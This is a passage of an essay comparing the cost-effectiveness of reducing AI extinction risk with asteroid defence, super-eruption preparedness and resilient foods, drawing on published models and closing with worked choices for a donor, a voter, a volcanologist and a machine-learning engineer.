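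AI still ranks above asteroids under most changes to the estimates. With the middle estimate for asteroids, AI loses its lead only if the chance of extinction by AI is below about 1 in 190,000. NASA's planned cut to $81 million once the telescope is nearly finished would reduce the lead from a factor of 710 to about 170. The lead also depends on tractability. By the earlier estimate, NASA's search solves roughly 13% of its problem per doubling. If AI work solves only 1% per doubling, the lead falls from 710 to 55, and for someone who is also 90% sure that competition makes AI's course unalterable, it falls to about 5.

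The order of AI and super-eruptions is much easier to reverse. With the superforecasters' median for AI and Ord's estimate for eruptions, eruptions rank ahead by about five to one. With Grilo's eruption estimate instead, AI ranks ahead by about six million to one. If annual spending on very large eruptions is $1 million rather than $10 million, the score for eruptions rises tenfold. Any claim about which of the two should get the next dollar therefore relies on a disputed extinction estimate and a spending total that nobody has calculated.

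### Counting deaths instead of extinction

A person who cares mainly about people alive today should compare the risks by expected deaths rather than by the chance of extinction. The earlier estimate for magnitude 7 eruptions was 260,000 deaths per century. For asteroids, Open Philanthropy's *Asteroid detection* cites a 2010 estimate of 91 deaths a year and a 2012 presentation's estimate of 64, falling to 33 by 2030. These rates give 3,300 to 9,100 deaths per century, which is consistent with the 8,000 implied by Ord's estimate.

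The superforecasters gave a 2.1% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, including a 0.38% chance of extinction. If every catastrophe short of extinction killed exactly a tenth, the expected death toll would be about 44 million. The same calculation with the AI experts' median estimates gives about 310 million.

With the same budgets as before, AI still scores about 1,000 times as high as asteroids, but magnitude 7 eruptions now score about 1,100 times as high as asteroids, so AI and eruptions are almost level. With the AI experts' figures, AI would score nearly seven times as high as eruptions, and a larger eruption budget of about $70 million would have the same effect. However, the calculation leaves out magnitude 8 eruptions. If one killed 1% of humanity, a 1 in 170 chance per century would add about 470,000 expected deaths and nearly triple the eruption score.

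### How powerless over AI a person would have to be

These ratios are for an average dollar or hour, but a particular person may have far less influence over AI than the average contributor. If AI leads another danger by L to one, that danger becomes the better choice for her when the ratio of her influence over AI to her influence over that danger is less than 1/L of the average contributor's ratio.

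| Measure | Asteroids win if her relative influence over AI is below | Eruptions win if it is below |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction | 1/710 | 1/6 |
| Expected deaths | 1/1,000 | about 1 |

Suppose an hour of her time on AI achieves a fiftieth as much as the average hour spent on it, while her work on asteroids or volcanoes would be about as effective as the average contributor's. By the extinction measure, an hour on AI would still do 14 times as much as an hour on asteroids, but an hour on volcanoes would do eight times as much as an hour on AI. Switching to asteroids is therefore justified only if she has extremely little influence over AI, while moderately low influence is enough to justify switching to volcanoes.

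The budgets already account for how few people work on volcanoes, so she shouldn't count that again when she estimates her personal influence. That estimate should cover her skills, contacts and job offers.

### What published models found

#### Asteroids

*Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (Matheny, 2007) estimates the cost of preventing an extinction-level impact. It considers a $20 billion system that would halve a 1 in 1,000,000 risk over a century, and assumes humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years with a population of 10 billion. The system would then save 8 billion years of life on average. The Lifeboat Foundation, which Matheny advised, reports his result as about $2.50 per year of life.

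Nearly all of that value lies in the distant future. If the 8 billion people alive today have 40 years left on average, the same system saves 160,000 years of their lives, at $125,000 per year of life. According to RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020), Matheny also argued that the benefit to the present generation alone would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year. Ord's estimate justifies much less spending. It implies 80 expected deaths a year, and if each life is worth $10 million, preventing all of them is worth $800 million a year. That is still more than twice NASA's current budget for planetary defence.

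The spending figures from that time are badly out of date. Resources' *The Case of the Menacing Asteroid* put American spending on detection at about $4 million a year. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* cites a 2010 report that estimated a fuller programme, including a deflection test, would cost $250 million a year for just under a decade. NASA has since carried out a deflection test and is building the telescope. Newberry's *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects* updated Matheny's work with newer risk estimates and the costs of real searches, and left deflection out of the main calculation. It is a better guide to past spending, but most of the large asteroids those searches looked for have now been catalogued, so the next dollar would reduce extinction risk less than the average past dollar did.

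#### Food that doesn't need sunlight

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) makes the most direct comparison with AI. Resilient foods, such as seaweed and mushrooms, are foods people could still produce if smoke or ash blocked the sun. The paper compares research and planning for these foods with AI safety research by how much of humanity's long-term potential each dollar would protect.

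It used a Monte Carlo model, in which a computer draws a value for each uncertain input from a plausible range, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. One version took some inputs from a survey of researchers on catastrophic risk, and Sandberg chose the inputs for the other. The main average inputs for food were:

| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of research and planning | $80 million | $40 million |
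| Annual chance of a full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Long-term potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the work would prevent | 30% | 20% |

Both versions also included smaller shocks that cut the world's harvest by about a tenth. The AI estimate was based on three assumptions: about 500 safety researchers would be working when dangerous systems arrived, doubling their work would prevent 3% of catastrophes, and each researcher would cost $6 million over a career. After allowing for diminishing returns and for new researchers who attract others, spending $1 million would remove about 0.003% of the AI risk. Assuming a $1.8 billion budget and a 5% reduction in risk per doubling gives a similar figure, 0.004%.

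Denkenberger and colleagues estimated that the first dollar spent on resilient foods would be 400 times as cost-effective as the next dollar spent on AI safety in the survey version, and 100 times in Sandberg's. The 100 millionth dollar was still six times as cost-effective in the survey version and four times in Sandberg's. They put the probability that resilient foods were the better choice at 98% or 99% for the first dollar, depending on the version, and at 84% or 93% for the 100 millionth. To reverse the result for the first dollar, they had to set three inputs to pessimistic values in one version and five in the other.

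Those probabilities cover only the uncertainty inside the model, and the inputs are weak. Only eight of the 32 researchers who received the survey replied, including two of the paper's authors. Four of the eight were affiliated with ALLFED, which ran the survey and promotes resilient foods. According to The Unjournal's public reviews of the paper, three of its four authors were associated with ALLFED, which could gain funding from the conclusion. One reviewer, Scott Janzwood, thought such ties were largely unavoidable because the people who know a subject well usually work on it. He also disclosed that Sandberg was a friend.

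The three reviewers gave the paper overall ratings of 40, 65 and 80 out of 100. Bates (2023) gave the lowest rating in *Evaluation 1 of "Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes"*. He objected that comparing food only with AI safety could make a mediocre food programme look excellent if AI safety were a poor use of money. He also objected that the model didn't discount future costs or benefits, and found it absurd that about $86 million of research could prevent about 40% of the harm from a nuclear war. The researchers conceded that their cost estimate was probably too low, and said they had wanted to attract new money to food, not take it from AI safety.

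Cost estimates can vary widely. *Speedrun*, an Effective Altruism Forum post from outside the group, put the cost of lowering existential risk by 0.01 percentage points through food trials at about $260 million, with a likely range of $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. The Denkenberger team's reply to the reviewers implies a cost of about $2 million for the same reduction.

The AI inputs are out of date. The paper put AI safety funding at about $10 million a year, and McAleese's count of 1,100 people is more than double the 500 researchers in the model. Updating the headcount alone would roughly halve the value of another researcher and strengthen the case for food. Forecasts that advanced AI will arrive sooner weaken that case, because advanced AI might either destroy humanity or make food shortages easier to solve.

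Someone choosing between AI and volcanoes can't use the result directly, because much of the benefit of spending on food comes from helping in a nuclear war. One magnitude 8 eruption every 17,000 years means an annual chance of about 0.006%, a hundredth of the survey version's figure for nuclear war. If eruptions of that size were the only danger, the first dollar spent on food would do about as much good as a dollar spent on AI safety, or slightly more, and the 100 millionth would do much less.

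#### How much to spend on AI risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) considers what Americans should pay to reduce the risk if they cared only about themselves. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's annual economic output per person.

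How much to pay depends on what the money achieves. In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone within ten years, half of that risk is unavoidable, and spending a full year's national output would remove half of the rest. If x is total spending in years of output, the remaining risk is:

0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5ˣ

The best choice is to spend 15.8% of output a year for ten years, a total of 1.58 years' output, which cuts the risk to 0.67%. The best annual rate rises to 16.9% if the danger is five years away and falls to 10.2% if it is twenty years away, because people then have longer to spread the cost.

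Jones then ran 10 million simulations with varying inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output a year, and was at least 1% in 65% of runs. In 33% of runs it was zero, usually because the danger was small and the spending ineffective.

In the main case, spending nothing is the best choice if the ten-year risk is below roughly 0.3%. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% by 2100 is about 0.05% per decade if the risk is spread evenly, which is too low to justify any spending under these assumptions. The AI experts' 3% is about 0.4% per decade, which is enough to justify some. If most of the danger falls within the next ten years, the risk for that decade is higher than these averages.

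The ranking could also change with the assumption about effectiveness. Under Jones's assumption, the next $1 million would remove a share of the AI risk about 3,500 times smaller than if each doubling of spending, starting from $1.8 billion, removed 5% of the risk. If his assumption held at today's level of spending, and asteroid work stayed at 5% per doubling, asteroid work would come out about five times better than AI work on the superforecasters' figures. But Jones was considering budgets hundreds of times larger than today's, and he assumed the effectiveness figure instead of measuring it. The first few billion dollars probably achieve more than his formula implies, because they can go to the best projects.

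### Objections to ranking dangers this way

#### The future may be short

Matheny's figure of $2.50 depends on humanity lasting another 1.6 million years. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that such calculations overstate the value of preventing extinction. They often count a reduction in this century's risk as a reduction for all time, leave out the other dangers that survivors would still face, and assume a very large future population.

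The effect of later dangers is easy to calculate. Suppose that every century has the same extinction risk r, and that a century of human life has value v. Once humanity survives this century, its expected future is worth v/r. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by f × r, which is worth:

f × r × v/r = f × v

Eliminating all of this century's risk is therefore worth only one century of human life, however high r is. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* concludes that people who believe the danger is high should value reducing it less, because a species that faces such danger every century probably won't last long anyway. If the total risk is one in six per century, as Ord estimates for this one, the expected future is six centuries instead of Matheny's 16,000, and Matheny's cost per year of life rises from $2.50 to nearly $7,000.

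Thorstad's conclusion changes if danger is high now but soon becomes very low. He thinks there is too little evidence for that. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* disagrees with him, and defenders of work on existential risk reply that even a small chance of lasting safety is enough to change the conclusion. A 1% chance of a safe future of 16,000 centuries adds 160 centuries to the expected length of the future, far more than the six expected without it. The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate.

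The dispute matters little for the choice between AI and asteroids. Preventing extinction preserves the same future whether the cause would have been an AI system or an asteroid, so a shorter future reduces the value of preventing either in the same proportion. A shorter future does strengthen the case for work on magnitude 7 eruptions, because that work mostly protects people alive at the time of the eruption.

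#### The case from present lives

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley avoid the dispute by leaving out the distant future. They also think that counting it would justify too much spending. RealClearScience describes one such calculation, which supports spending $750 trillion a year on asteroid defence. That is over nine times the world's economic output and far more than any democracy would accept.

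They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Their proposed American programme against engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would cost up to $400 billion over ten years and lower the chance of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today, so the programme would pass a cost-benefit test even if it counted only the benefits to them.

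The weakest assumption is that the programme lowers risk by 0.1 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley defend mainly by saying that it is a low bar. At most $10 billion of the programme is for AI, so we can't infer much about AI spending in particular from the total. But by the same calculation, that $10 billion only has to lower the chance of a catastrophe by more than about 1 in 65,000 to be worth spending.

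Asteroids do worse by this test. Ord's figure implies between three and four expected American deaths a year. At $7 million per life, eliminating the risk of extinction by asteroid would be worth about $24 million a year to Americans. NASA's larger budget needs other justifications, such as protection from smaller asteroids, benefits to other countries and scientific discoveries.

#### False precision

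A figure such as 84% can look like the result of repeated trials even if it comes from a few people's guesses. Janzwood warned that a policymaker might misread it this way and suggested also giving the result in words. Jones admits he can't say exactly how much should be spent, according to Gilson (2026), who wrote about his work for Stanford.

Someone who gives to asteroid defence because AI seems hopeless, without calculating anything, is still guessing how tractable AI work is. Writing the calculation down lets other people see that guess and change it. How precise the estimates need to be depends on how far apart the options are. If every input could be wrong by a factor of ten, the errors could far outweigh a sixfold lead. A 710-fold lead would survive any one such error, but three in the same direction would reverse it.

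#### Spreading the effort

Janzwood also thinks that research funding should be somewhat diversified across dangers. For a government or a large foundation, diminishing returns support this. If returns on every problem are logarithmic, the best way to divide a budget is in proportion to each problem's risk times its tractability. On Ord's risk estimates, and assuming equal tractability, super-eruptions should receive $1 for every $1,000 that goes to AI. With an AI budget of $1.8 billion, super-eruptions would receive $1.8 million, less than a fifth of current spending, which is guessed to be $10 million. If the superforecasters' median replaces Ord's estimate for AI, the amount for super-eruptions rises to about $47 million, nearly five times that guess.

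A $1,000 gift is too small to change which cause is best, so dividing it doesn't make it more effective. Splitting it equally between AI and asteroids would lose nearly half of the expected benefit. The donor might still reasonably split it to keep learning about both fields, or because she would regret backing the wrong one.

### Four people choosing

#### A donor with $1,000

If doubling a field's budget would solve 5% of its problem, $1,000 for AI safety or for very large eruptions saves nearly two lives on average, using the expected deaths above. The same money saves less than 0.01 lives if spent on asteroids and about 0.2 if given to an effective health charity. The health charity saves more lives than both AI and eruption work if doubling their budgets would solve less than about 0.6% of the problem. A donor who doubts that AI or volcano funding would achieve that much should give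 to the health charity.

If she cares most about extinction, AI is the better choice, but she should avoid what the large funders already pay for. A small advocacy group or a candidate in a close primary may be able to use her money when a foundation's isn't available. Political gifts are also urgent, because they have to arrive before the vote. If she cares most about people alive today, the volcano charity is a serious alternative. Her $1,000 would cover about 7% of the cost of its planned policy event in Geneva, and she could ask afterwards what the event achieved.

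#### A voter with two hours a month

Someone with twenty-four hours a year can make a dozen well-timed calls and do some organising, but can't start a new career. One call about an AI bill might have a 1 in 8 million chance of changing the law, on the cautious estimate given earlier. If that change lowers the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, the call lowers it by about 1 in 80 billion.

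The earlier estimate for the 2025 campaign implied that a message to Congress about NASA brings in $63 for asteroid work. Even at 13% per doubling, that money would lower the chance of extinction by only about 1 in 29 trillion. The AI call would lower it by about 360 times as much, so the two would be equal if the law were 360 times less effective than assumed.

She should save most of her hours for the weeks before a vote or a primary instead of spending two every month. If her state legislature is considering an AI bill, she should contact her own state legislator first. A yearly message supporting NASA's asteroid budget takes only ten minutes, so it leaves nearly all her time for other work.

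#### A volcanologist

The average figures put AI ahead of super-eruptions by about six to one for extinction, and level with magnitude 7 eruptions for deaths. But a volcanologist can contribute more than average to work on volcanoes, because she can trace an unexplained layer of ash, judge whether a volcano is becoming restless and get a hearing from disaster agencies. In AI policy she would start as a junior, competing with hundreds of others.

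If a year of her work on volcanoes is worth twenty of the average contributor's in that field, and a year of her work on AI would be worth only one of the average contributor's in AI, staying is about three times as good, even by the extinction measure. The AI experts' 3% estimate would reverse that, because it raises AI's lead to about 50 to one. So the case for leaving depends on her accepting one of the higher estimates of AI risk and a low estimate of eruption risk.

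Her field is urgent too, since a magnitude 7 eruption has about a 1 in 60 chance of happening in the next ten years. Paid jobs in this work are scarce, so the practical choice may be to keep her university job and shift her research towards the largest eruptions and the food shortages they could cause. She can still consider AI when she votes and donates, because neither uses her expertise.

#### A machine-learning engineer

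A machine-learning engineer could write software that finds asteroids in telescope images, and astronomers would use it. By the extinction measure, though, his work on asteroids would have to be about 710 times as effective, relative to the average, as his work on AI for the two to be equally valuable. That is very unlikely, because AI safety organisations and government institutes need his skills.

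He could choose an AI job that does harm, so whether the job helps at all matters more than the exact size of AI's lead. If a job has a 75% chance of reducing AI risk and a 25% chance of increasing it by the same amount, the 710-fold lead falls by half to 355-fold, which is still overwhelming. If the chances are 50% each, the job's expected benefit is zero, and the asteroid software is better because its benefit is tiny but fairly certain.

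An offer to test models for dangerous behaviour, with the right to publish the results, is likely to be well above 50%. An offer to make models more capable at a frontier company may be below it, even if he hopes to influence his colleagues. If that is his only offer, he could take an ordinary software job and donate part of his salary while he builds a record in safety research. A five-year doctorate makes sense if the important decisions are twenty years off, but if they fall within the next five, he would do more by applying now for work he can already do.
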